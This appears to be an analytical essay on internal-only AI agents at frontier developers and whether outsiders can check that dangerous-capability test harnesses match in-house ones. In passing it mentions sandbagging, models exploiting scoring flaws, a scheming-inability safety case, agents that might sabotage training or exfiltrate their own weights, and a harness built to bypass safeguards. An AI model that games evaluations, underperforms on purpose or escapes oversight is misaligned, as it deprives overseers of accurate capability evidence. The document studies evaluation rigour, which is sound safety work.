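# Internal-only agents at AI developers and whether outsiders can check the strength of evaluation harnesses

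## Models, harnesses and dangerous-capability tests

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test new models for abilities that could help cause severe harm, such as designing a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network. If a model fails these tests, its developer may say that it lacks the ability and apply lighter safeguards. The same companies use their models for their own research and programming, often before release and sometimes through software that no customer can get. A model used this way is an internal-only agent, which outsiders cannot obtain because the model, the software around it or both are unreleased. That software affects how well the model performs, both in tests and in internal use. So an outsider who reads that a model failed a test has reason to ask whether the test software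 was as good as the software the developer's own staff use.

### From a model to an agent

A large language model takes in text that software has split into tokens, which are small numbered pieces, and produces more tokens. On its own, it cannot open a file or run a program. To do these things it needs a harness, the software around a model that lets it act. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), a guide for outside testers, lists prompts, tools, control logic, memory and retries among a harness's parts. Many authors call a harness a scaffold.

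An agent is a model together with a harness, working through a task over many steps. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who tests an agent is testing both the model and the harness. Anthropic also uses the term "evaluation harness" for the separate infrastructure that hands out test tasks, records the attempts and grades them. The worry about internal-only agents concerns the harness through which the model acts.

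Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In Bolin's example a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file, the document that introduces the project to newcomers. The work then goes round a loop:

1. The harness assembles a prompt. Ahead of the user's request it puts general instructions, a list of tools the model may call, the permissions that apply to files and the network, and the name of the current folder.
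2. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final message or a request for a tool. Here it requests a command that prints the README.
3. The harness runs the command.
4. The harness adds the request and its result to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole thing back to the model.
5. The model reads the result and may request another tool. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user instead.

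One request can involve hundreds of tool calls, and each one lengthens the prompt. Every model has a context window, a limit on the number of tokens it can handle at once, so the harness eventually has to remove material. Codex does this by compaction, which replaces the accumulated record with a shorter one when it passes a set length. In an early version, the user had to trigger compaction by hand and the model wrote a summary; Codex now does it automatically. The model loses any detail left out of the shorter record unless it can find it again with a tool.

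The designer of a harness also chooses whether it stops after a failed step, shows the model the error, or runs the step again. OpenAI notes that a harness that tracks progress and retries failed actions may let a model finish a long task that the same model never completes in a simpler harness.

### Tests for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. It usually covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on practice among the industry body's member developers, describes several methods. The cheapest is to compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model already judged safe enough. A developer can also test for a specific ability that experts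 consider a bottleneck, such as the laboratory skills a novice would need to make a pathogen. The most realistic and expensive method is to simulate a large part of an attack, for instance by having novices attempt a harmless stand-in for the real task, some with the model's help and some without.

Developers use the results to judge whether a model has crossed thresholds set in advance in their published safety frameworks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, provides an example. One of Anthropic's thresholds, CB-2, concerns whether a model can stand in for the specialists whose scarcity holds back the development of novel chemical and biological weapons. One test relevant to this threshold is an RNA design task. The model receives RNA sequences with scores from an undisclosed experiment, predicts the scores of further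 sequences, and designs new ones meant to score highly. Anthropic allowed two hours of tool use, one million tokens, a graphics processor and standard scientific software, and ran eight attempts. It compared the results with those of 57 people who had taken the same test. Apart from the RNA data, nearly everything in this description is part of the harness or the budget, and different choices might have produced a different score.

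Mythos 5.1 matched the best human participants. Anthropic still concluded that the model falls short of CB-2, because Anthropic considers success on the task necessary but not sufficient to show the capability, and because experts who worked with the model found it weak at original ideas and strategic judgment. Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold therefore involves weighing many pieces of evidence, only some of which are automated test scores.

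Developers run most of these tests themselves. Anthropic says it ran most of the tests on its own model, and that outside evaluators tested some versions. One of those evaluators, the nonprofit METR, had findings on AI research ability that were consistent with Anthropic's. Government institutes also test models. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for another model, Claude Opus 5, includes results from the UK AI Security Institute, which tested the model on cyber ranges (simulated networks built for practising attacks).

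Developers publish test results mainly in the system card, the document that accompanies a model and reports its tests and safeguards. Anthropic also issues periodic risk reports that cover all its models together, with sensitive parts removed from the public version. Outside evaluators often publish their own reports.

A score also depends on how many tries the model gets. Model outputs vary from run to run, so testers repeat each task and count the successes. Anthropic distinguishes the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts from the chance that all $k$ succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, these chances are $1-(1-p)^k$ and $p^k$. A model that succeeds 5% of the time on a single try has about a 64% chance of at least one success in twenty. An attacker who can retry cheaply and needs only one success cares about the 64% figure. For this reason,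 OpenAI recommends that evaluators consider the expected cost of a success alongside the success rate.

### The inability claim

A developer makes an inability claim when it argues that a model is not dangerous because it failed dangerous-capability tests. Under the strict definition in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), inability means that the model could not perform the dangerous action even if it were sufficiently motivated and nothing else stood in its way. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this claim from two others, that the developer's safeguards would stop the model and that the model would reliably behave well even though it could do harm. An inability claim is the simplest of the three because it relies on neither safeguards nor good behaviour, and this explains much of its appeal.

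Developers have relied heavily on inability arguments, which "have been core to safety cases so far", according to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) expected inability arguments to become less central as models crossed successive thresholds. That has begun to happen. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out critical cyber capabilities in a model, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) places that model at the Critical level outright. But Anthropic was still making inability claims about novel biological weapons and automated AI research in September 2026.

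Goemans and colleagues lay out the argument as a chain. It starts from a threat model, an account of who could cause the harm and how: in their example, a person without technical expertise uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Next come proxy tasks, safe exercises that call on the same skills, here puzzles in which the solver must break into a system to find a hidden string of text. Then come the results, measured against what people at different skill levels can do. Reduced to its core, the reasoning runs:

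1. The model failed the tests.
2. The tests drew out the best performance the model can give.
3. Therefore the model lacks the capability.

The proxy tasks also have to resemble the real danger, which is a substantial assumption. If they do so perfectly, the first premise is easy to establish, since anyone with the records can count the failures. Nearly all the remaining difficulty is in the second premise, which concerns elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance.

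To say that a model has a capability is to say that *some* realistic setup exists in which it succeeds. One genuine success settles the matter, however crude the harness. A failure shows only that this particular setup did not work. (Apparent successes can mislead too, when a model exploits a flaw in the scoring. OpenAI cites a METR test of GPT-5.4 in which the removal of such cases cut the length of task the model could handle from about 13 hours to about 6. Reviewers can find that kind of error by reading the record of the run. A success that a better harness would have produced leaves no record.)

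The weight of a failed test depends heavily on the second premise. Let $e$ be the probability that a test would bring out the capability if the model had it. A model without the capability always fails, and a model with it fails with probability $1-e$, so a failure is $1/(1-e)$ times as likely from an incapable model as from a capable one. With a strong setup, say $e=0.9$, the ratio is 10, and a reader who started at even odds should be about 91% confident that the capability is absent. At $e=0.5$ the figure is 67%, and at $e=0.1$ it is 53%, barely above the starting 50%. Repeating the test in the same poor harness adds less evidence than the number of failures suggests, because a single defect can explain them all.

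Two papers describe what would make $e$ high. Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, make reliable elicitation a separate premise, which is that the model still fails the test tasks after developers fine-tune it on them. Goemans and colleagues' most demanding standard adds tools and a well-built harness, either of which can improve performance dramatically, and has testers keep refining the setup until further work brings little gain. They also distinguish two ways elicitation can fall short: the testers may not try hard enough, or the model may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. A weak harness is an example of the first and doesn't require anyone to be deceptive.

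The standard a test must meet depends on the threat model. If the threat is a novice with ordinary tools, testers need only match what a novice could put together. The standard is higher if the threat is a state or the developer's own staff. Goemans and colleagues suggest that testers follow public leaderboards and developer forums to keep up with the best methods. They concede that this always gives an imperfect picture, since some actors have reasons to keep their improvements secret. They therefore suggest setting thresholds low enough that a later jump in performance would not reach a dangerous level. The Frontier Model Forum likewise advises developers to leave a margin for better techniques, because a model may fail a test with today's tools and pass it with later ones. Developers need some idea of how large the jump could be to follow either recommendation.

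Google DeepMind published a case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months reviewing it, as they report in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They could not tell whether the "AI model" in the claim meant the language model alone or also its harness, long-term memory and tools. They judged that the model's failures on the tests gave moderate support to the narrow claim that it does poorly on those tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks the ability in actual use. The harness was one reason, but they also found that the tests were narrow, were less independent of one another than their number suggested, and did not rule out sandbagging. The reviewers had little contact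 with Google DeepMind and could not establish whether the company had used the case to make a decision or meant it as research.

A later reworking of the same case, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), keeps open, and rates high, the objection that a harness, tools, memory and accumulated context might add a capacity for stealth that the evaluated model did not have. It proposes resting the case mainly on safeguards, so that a failure of the inability argument does less damage. The objection matters even though an ability added by the harness does not refute a claim about the model alone, because the people at risk face the whole agent.

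Some inability claims are better supported than this. Anthropic reports that better harnesses and prompts partly remedied Mythos 5.1's weaknesses in biology, but that gaps in knowledge and original thinking remained "even with persistent effort". This supports the second premise, though readers have to take the quality of that effort on trust. For automated AI research, Anthropic no longer gives much weight to scores on automated research tasks, because recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them. It still uses an index built from benchmark scores to judge whether progress is speeding up, but it relies chiefly on its staff's experience of using the model in their daily work, so the main evidence comes from the in-house setup itself. Outsiders see Anthropic's summary of that experience, without specific examples.

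AI developers have internal agents that outsiders cannot see or use. The result of a dangerous-capability test depends in part on the harness the testers gave the model. Outsiders cannot compare that harness with the one the developer's staff use, so they cannot tell how much it proves when a model fails to complete the test's tasks.

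## What counts as an internal-only agent

An agent is internal-only unless its developer has released both the model and the harness. Each counts as released if customers or the public can run it, or can rebuild it from what the developer has published. A diagram of the harness in a blog post is not enough, and neither is private access for a chosen evaluator, who can study the agent but cannot pass it on.

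### Three combinations of model and harness

A developer can run a publicly available model in a harness that it keeps internal. Google appears to have done this in November 2026 with Cogentic, a system from Google Research and Google DeepMind in which many agents work on one mathematical problem. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* that Cogentic runs on Gemini 4 and wrote all six papers that Google posted on November 25. However, Gemini 4 has more than one version, and customers may not have access to the one used for these papers.

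The reverse is an unreleased model in a released harness. Anthropic describes an example from its work on the Riemann zeta function. An unreleased research version of Claude found a new lower bound over two sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent.

Both parts can also be unreleased. On December 2, 2026, Google DeepMind began posting two number theory papers. The arguments came from Cogentic running on an unreleased version of Gemini 4, according to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (2026).

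The problem of hidden harness strength arises for Cogentic, whose harness is hidden, but not for the zeta work. A tester with access to the research version of Claude could install Claude Code, the same harness Anthropic's staff used. That tester would still need to know whether Anthropic's published test results covered this model or only related models it had released. The same question arises for a model in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, the report refers to two internal models. Anthropic intends to keep one of them, Model 2, for internal use only, and describes it as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". If Mythos 5 fails a test, that is weaker evidence about Model 2 than about Mythos 5 itself, and testing Mythos 5 with a better harness would not fully solve this.

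### What staff may have that testers lack

An agent can be stronger in-house partly because of things outside its harness's code, such as access to private information. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that when Anthropic had Mythos 5 review the August Risk Report, the model could read the company's own code, documents and Slack messages. An outside tester could connect the same model to a Slack workspace, but not to Anthropic's.

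An agent's permissions can matter as much as its information. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the incident and access to the computing cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, tested one setting at a time, and found the debugging flag responsible in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken two to three days. An agent can't show this ability in a test environment without a live cluster. Staff may also run agents with fewer restrictions than a customer or a tester would accept. One of the incidents Mowshowitz lists from the August report involved unmonitored and unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

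Staff can put many agents on one problem and let them run for a long time. In the zeta work, Claude first generated and tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Told to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, further instances of Claude that each took on part of the job. Together they ran 2,400 shell commands and wrote hundreds of Python scripts. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens, whereas Anthropic's RNA design test allowed Mythos 5.1 one million tokens. The tasks are too different for this comparison to prove anything about the RNA result, but it suggests how many more tokens staff may use when they want an answer.

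The skill of the people giving the instructions is another factor. The Anthropic employee who ran the zeta sessions, Jarred Sumner, is not a mathematician. He told Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, left the mathematical choices to the model, and sent it back to work when it failed. Willison (2026) reproduces prompts from Anthropic's July 2026 work on cryptography that show similar persistence. In one, the operator says that models tend to think a problem is impossible and so don't try, and that they need a lot of prompting. In both projects, knowing the model's habits seems to have been more useful than knowing the subject. A tester could easily copy this approach, but would first have to know about it.

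Of these differences, the tools and the software that coordinates a team of agents are part of the harness. Data, permissions, budgets and operators' skill are conditions under which the harness runs. A tester who reproduced the harness exactly but none of these conditions could still get a weaker agent than the one the staff use.

### Hard cases

Suppose a developer sells a coding agent, and its staff run the same program with extra features switched on. The staff version is internal-only if those features change what the agent can do, for example by adding a longer memory or a tool that starts other agents. A staff-only colour scheme would not count. The product's name doesn't identify the version, because two people who say they use Claude Code may be using different harnesses. Favaro and Clark report figures from staff sessions in Claude Code but do not state whether the staff's copy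 differs from the customers'.

A shipped agent that staff use on private code is harder to classify. Customers can use the same agent on their own code, so it still counts as shipped. But if the threat model is an agent tampering with the developer's training software, access to that software affects what the agent can do, and a test without that access may miss something.

An engineer's private script counts as a harness if it runs a model through a task in steps. On Anthropic's engineering blog, one engineer describes a "bare-bones" setup for running several copies of Claude in parallel. The script creates a shared code repository and gives each agent its own container, an isolated environment. Each agent copies the repository, makes its changes and sends them back. It locks a problem before starting on it so that other agents don't work on the same one. This was an internal-only agent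 until the engineer published the description, which lets any competent programmer build something similar. Harnesses this small are easy to write, and a large developer may have hundreds of them with nobody keeping a list. They all fall under the definition, but anyone compiling an inventory would need a cut-off, such as whether the script let a model do something that the standard harness did not.

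A single expensive run also counts, even if nobody repeats it, because one genuine success is enough to show a capability. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude could find mathematical flaws in cryptographic algorithms. One target was HAWK, a candidate for a new digital signature standard. According to a post on the forum LessWrong, *notes on the anthropic cryptographic blogpost*, the harness resembled Claude Code and supported several agents in a sandbox, two agents working together discovered the key idea, and the effort took about 60 hours and $100,000. A developer that described only its staff's daily use of agents would leave out such runs, which are the most likely to show the upper limit of what a model can do.

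An agent that is expensive to run is not internal-only if the model and the harness are both available, because anyone with $100,000 can repeat the run. The HAWK agent is only partly available to outsiders. Anthropic published prompts and a code repository, as Willison notes, but used a harness similar to Claude Code rather than Claude Code itself.

Lastly, if a developer releases an agent three months after its staff began using it, the agent is internal-only for those three months and shipped afterwards, so any statement about its status needs a date. Favaro and Clark's charts list "Mythos Preview (internal access)" separately from Mythos Preview, which shows that Anthropic's staff had that model before its release. Outsiders can test the agent that staff used only if the developer sells that same version. In May 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) offered its multi-agent research system, Co-Scientist,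 to individual researchers through an experimental tool called Hypothesis Generation, which may not match what the company runs internally. Staff may also have moved to a newer version by the time outsiders get access.

### Everyday use at Anthropic

Anthropic published its August 2026 Risk Report on August 14. It covers February to July and is 186 pages long, according to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) summarises what the company disclosed about in-house use. Its staff use its most capable models extensively for research and engineering, and Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that goes into its production codebases. Anthropic says AI assistance makes its research significantly faster, but it does not yet believe the work is moving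 twice as fast as it otherwise would. It still rates the risk from automated research as low, with less conviction than before, partly because its best task-based tests no longer separate strong models from stronger ones. (METR (2026) reviewed the corresponding section of the February report.)

Favaro and Clark report in their essay that the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day (that is, added it to the company's shared codebase) in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. They also report that Claude had written more than 80% of the merged code as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a similar figure for OpenAI in April, although it included code that models had only co-written.

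Anthropic cautions that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Its other figures are lower. In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on its research teams, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI, which Anthropic suspects is also somewhat too high. The August report's estimate for research as a whole is less than twofold. These numbers can all be roughly right, because they measure different things. An engineer who writes code eight times as fast still has to wait for someone to review it, and Favaro and Clark report that human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

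None of this is good evidence of a hidden harness. The essay's session success rates come from Claude Code, which customers also have. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by another instance of Claude. Better models could account for much of that rise, as could changes to Claude Code or to the tasks staff chose to hand over, and Anthropic does not separate these causes. It has described its in-house setup only in general terms. Agents run code and delegate hours of work to other agents, and an automated reviewer reads proposed changes before they merge. The essay does not list staff-only tools, give typical token budgets or explain how the staff's settings differ from a customer's.

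In one research project, Anthropic set a group of agents to work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared findings with one another. They were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of it in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

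### The 3-SAT algorithm

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether $n$ true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes time exponential in $n$ in the worst case. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than $n$.

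According to the accompanying three-sentence provenance statement, an internal Claude research model found the core algorithm on October 16, with 14 million output tokens and no human input, and Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The statement does not include the harness, the tools, or the number of agents. Fourteen million tokens could be the output of one agent that worked for a very long time, or of a hundred agents that produced 140,000 tokens each. It also does not include how many earlier runs failed. Success on the first attempt would suggest a more reliable agent than success on the hundredth.

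The proof was later turned into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Anthropic's paper, which Novaknown quotes in *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), says that AI models wrote the Lean proof and other instances of the same models reviewed it. Several instances therefore took part at that stage, but this reveals little about how the search for the algorithm was organised.

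As a result, an outsider cannot tell which kind of internal-only agent this was. The model was unreleased. If it ran in Claude Code, as in the zeta work, the only open question is about the model. If Anthropic built a special harness for the search, it is also unclear how much the harness contributed. Anthropic disclosed more about its cryptography work in July, so disclosing this little is not a fixed company policy.

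### Google DeepMind's number theory papers

Whole numbers break down into primes in only one way. This rule can fail in some larger number systems, called quadratic fields, and an object called the class group measures how badly. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted the average size of certain parts of these groups. The longer of Google DeepMind's two papers proves one of their predictions, that for imaginary quadratic fields the average size of the part called the 5-torsion subgroup is exactly 2.

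Google has disclosed much more about Cogentic's design than Anthropic has about its 3-SAT search. The fullest account is *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan). At the start of each round, an orchestrator splits the problem into several approaches, which independent provers pursue in parallel. One set of reviewers then examines each draft by itself, and another compares the round's drafts to find shared blind spots. Reviewers must assume that every step is wrong and every citation false until strictly proved otherwise. When they reject a draft, the system keeps any intermediate results that hold up, checks them again and enters them in a permanent ledger, which also records dead ends. The orchestrator only allocates effort and may not guess at answers or favour an approach. A separate process translates the finished proof into Lean.

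Carlo Pagano, a number theorist at Concordia University and Google DeepMind, guided the work and used another internal agent, Aletheia 2, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026). Cogentic first improved a bound that had stood for 26 years, then showed that the average was finite, and found the exact value after the research team pressed it to continue. Pagano worked out the central idea from the finished proof, generalised it and gave it back to the agents, which used it to find a new proof of a theorem from 1971 and to produce the second paper. The later results therefore depended on the harness, the model and a specialist, and Google has published a description that might help a tester for only one of the three.

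Even that description would not be enough to rebuild Cogentic. According to Radar Digital, the public repository held the two papers and the project's documentation on December 3, so it had no code for the harness. Xinzhiyuan's account does not give the number of provers, the token count or the cost. Google had said even less about the six November papers. Yang Liang (2026) reports in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论* that Google issued no blog post or press release, and that the repository described Cogentic as working from the original problem statements with no mathematician involved.

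An unreleased harness is not necessarily stronger than one on sale. Google also sells a multi-agent harness, Teamwork, in its Antigravity product, and its agents likewise criticise one another's work and try again over hours or days. Google (2026) reports that Teamwork, with the model Gemini 3.7 Flash, solved seven open problems in mathematics and computer science, some with proofs of more than 40 pages. Measuring how much Cogentic adds would require running both harnesses with the same model on the same problems, which only Google can currently do.

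## When a test harness has to match the in-house agent

Whether a hidden in-house harness weakens an inability claim depends on who would be running the agent when it did harm. In an essay on the limits of testing before release, METR argues that such tests suit products whose main risks come from their users. It lists dangers that exist even if the developer never releases the model: someone may steal it, employees may misuse it, or agents inside the company may pursue goals that nobody intended. The harness around the model differs across these cases, so the harness a tester has to match also differs.

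### What to match in each threat model

If the danger is that a customer will misuse a released model, the staff's private tools hardly matter, because the customer will never have them. The test harness has to be as good as the best one a capable outsider could build with the money and time they would plausibly spend. This standard rises while the model is on sale, partly because outsiders can now use models to write harnesses. OpenAI describes a test in which specialists at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used Codex to build a custom harness for attacking GPT-5.5's safeguards. The harness inserted a reusable bypass pattern and kept it in the conversation from turn to turn. The in-house harness still helps forecast what outsiders could achieve, because if a developer's staff have found a way to double a model's success rate, outsiders may well find it too.

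A thief who copies a model's weights (the numbers that training produced) can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring. The thief could probably take the in-house harness too, because it is ordinary code, far smaller than the weights, and engineers use it all day. A harness that relies on internal services might not work elsewhere, though. The test harness should be as strong as the best one the thief could build or steal. A developer that leaves its own tools out of this comparison should explain why someone able to steal the weights couldn't steal the tools as well.

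For automated AI research, the in-house agent is the source of the risk. In February 2026, one of Anthropic's thresholds was a model's ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. A model with this ability would work in Anthropic's harness, on Anthropic's computers. The harnesses outsiders could build do not matter here, because outsiders do not train Claude. A test with a weaker harness than Anthropic's measures a different agent from the one that might speed up the research.

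A test for harm done by in-house agents should use a harness at least as strong as the in-house one. An agent that sabotages a training run, or copies its own weights out of the company, starts with the tools and permissions that its developer gave it. It might also add to them, since an agent that can write code can write itself a new tool or start a second agent with different instructions. A test for misuse by employees should also use at least the in-house harness, because an employee has the in-house agent and knows how to get the most out of it. METR recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before their staff use a model widely. A test timed to the release date could come months after the agent started work.

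### The elicitation clause in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's voluntary code for AI developers draws a similar distinction in Appendix 3.2 of its safety and security chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI). According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts developed the code to help companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

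Developers that sign the Code commit themselves to "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Their techniques must "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" and also the risk that the model deceives its testers, for instance by sandbagging. The examples given are "adapting test-time compute, rate limits, scaffolding, and tools", along with fine-tuning and prompt engineering. Two minimum duties follow:

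1. Signatories must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario".
2. They must also "match the expected use context" of the model, for example through "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access".

Signatories work out the expected context by looking at integrations into AI systems that are "planned or considered for the model". They also look at integrations "currently used for similar models", if they know of them and "cannot exclude a similar use of their model".

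The duty about misuse actors covers customers and thieves. In-house agents seem to fall under the duty about use context, because the glossary defines use of a model as "use of the model by the Signatory or other actors". On this reading, a developer whose staff will run a new model in a private harness has to test it in an equivalent harness. If the staff already run the previous model that way, the developer can hardly claim not to know about the integration. The Code's list of risks also supports this reading, because it includes loss of control over models that create or improve other AI models on their own.

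A signatory could argue, however, that an engineer's script is not an integration into an AI system. The Code does not define "equivalent", and it defines the state of the art as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, which leaves open whether one company's secret methods count. Appendix 3.4 also requires computing budgets large enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, but it sets no figures. Signatories' reports to the EU's AI Office will be the main evidence of how strictly they read these provisions.

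### OpenAI's table of claims and harnesses

OpenAI's playbook of May 2026 approaches the problem from the tester's side. It includes a table that pairs each kind of claim with a suitable harness, which in condensed form runs:

| Claim | Harness | Evidence to report |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability:** the system can complete a type of task when the setup draws out its strongest credible performance | The strongest credible setup, with the harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use | Harness, tools, guidance on elicitation, budget, and why the setup is a credible proxy |
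| **Comparison:** one system outperforms another under a shared setup | A shared harness, or a fixed set chosen in advance, with the same tasks, scoring and budget | Tasks, tools, scoring, harness, budget, cost and known limitations |
| **Safeguards:** the protections are sufficient against the relevant attack | A setup designed to produce the strongest credible attack by the relevant adversary | The safeguards tested, the attack strategy, its harness and the effort allowed |

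A claim that a system lacks a capability needs the kind of harness in the capability row. OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation a measurement failure. If the score is still rising after testers have done all the elicitation they can, OpenAI wants them to report it as a lower bound. It concedes that a harness built specially for each task and system would be ideal, but considers this impractical for now.

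The capability row refers to what "a capable user" would do. That suits misuse by customers, but no row covers the developer's own staff. OpenAI's request that capability evaluators use Codex as "a common floor" for its models has the same limitation. It asks them to run at least a baseline through the interface that users are likely to rely on. This keeps testers from reporting failures on tasks that any customer could have completed with Codex. For automated AI research, it ensures only that the test harness is no weaker than the shipped agent. The in-house agent may be much stronger than the shipped one, or no stronger. OpenAI also gives evaluators specific guidance on maximum elicitation, which could narrow any gap if it includes what the staff have learned.

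### Defining the parity claim

The parity claim is that the test harness draws out at least as much from the model as the in-house harness does. To make this precise, fix the model and let $S(h,T,b)$ be its success rate when it works through harness $h$ on a family of tasks $T$, with budget $b$ for each attempt. Parity holds within a tolerance $\delta$ if

$$S(h_{\text{test}},T,b) \;\ge\; S(h_{\text{in-house}},T,b)-\delta .$$

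The claim is one-sided because a test harness that outperforms the in-house one does not weaken an inability claim. How large the tolerance $\delta$ can be depends on the decision. If a developer treats a success rate of $\tau$ as dangerous, the test supports an inability claim only when $S(h_{\text{test}},T,b)+\delta<\tau$, which means the in-house agent's success rate is also below $\tau$.

In a hypothetical case, a developer sets its danger threshold at 40% success on a family of network attacks. The model succeeds 20% of the time in the test harness, so the developer reports that it is only halfway to the threshold. In the staff's harness, the same model succeeds 45% of the time, so the agent in daily use is already over the threshold. To rely on the test, the developer would have needed the success rates in the two harnesses to differ by less than 20 points, but they differ by 25. A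 claim that they differ by at most 25 points would be true but wouldn't help, because it would allow a success rate of up to 45% in the staff's harness.

Small tolerances are hard to establish. OpenAI reports in the GPT-5.5 system card that the model solved 66.7% of AISI's expert-level cyber tasks on a single try, with a margin of error of 15.9 points. If a tester measured two harnesses independently, each with that margin, the difference between them would have a margin of about 22 points. Running both on the same tasks would reduce it, because variation in task difficulty would partly cancel out, but a tolerance of five points would still require a much larger test.

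An average score can also hide which tasks a harness solves. Two harnesses might both score 20% on ten tasks, one by solving two easy tasks every time and the other by solving the two most dangerous. Requiring parity on every task in the family would be safer for an inability claim, but it would take many more runs.

### Why harnesses have no single ranking

The definition refers to a task family because a harness that is better for one kind of task may be worse for another. For example, compaction and planning before each action both help keep an agent on track during a network attack of several hundred steps. In a ten-step puzzle, there is nothing to compact, and planning uses tokens that could have gone toward another attempt. A simple loop without either feature might do better on the puzzle but run out of context on the attack.

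Researchers have found this kind of reversal repeatedly. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) tested 66 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. For four of the five models that ran in several harnesses, the best harness changed from one benchmark to another. The fifth, Kimi, scored highest in a harness called openJiuwen on all three benchmarks, by 5.6 to 11.1 points. Models started nearly all repairs to their own mistakes, so these differences may have depended largely on whether the harness returned errors in a form the model could use. Kimi, which often produced malformed tool requests, did best in openJiuwen, while GPT did best in a much leaner harness. The harness sold by a model's own developer was not reliably the best for it.

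So a developer can establish parity on software tasks and still be wrong to assume it on biology tasks. Parity for last year's model also doesn't guarantee parity for this year's, as the results below from a benchmark called CORE-Bench show.

### Buying more attempts

A tester who cannot get the in-house harness can sometimes compensate by paying for more attempts. In the invented example, the test agent succeeds on 20% of single attempts and the in-house agent on 45%. Three independent attempts would give the test agent a 49% chance of at least one success, and five would give it a 67% chance ($1-0.8^5$). This gets more expensive with a worse harness, since a test agent with a 2% success rate would need 30 attempts to pass 45%.

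Staff can also retry. At a 45% success rate per attempt, five attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success, while the weaker harness needs 14 attempts to reach the same chance. A comparison should therefore account for how many attempts staff would actually make.

Retries help only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. This is easy in a cyber test, where the agent either finds the hidden string or doesn't. But if the task is to propose a promising research direction, a person has to read every answer and may pick the wrong one. Retries also don't help if the model never succeeds in that harness, for instance because it loses the early part of a long record every time.

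If 20% is an average over tasks, the formula gives an upper limit on what retries could achieve, even with a reliable check. A model might solve one task in five every time and never solve the others, so it would still score 20% after five attempts. Real results fall between these extremes. OpenAI reports that on AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 rose from 66.7% with one attempt to 90.5% with five, and GPT-5.4 from 52.4% to 71.4%. If every task had been equally hard and every attempt independent, both models would have exceeded 97% with five attempts. A tester who relies on retries to make up for a weak harness should measure the gain directly.

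### What larger budgets reveal

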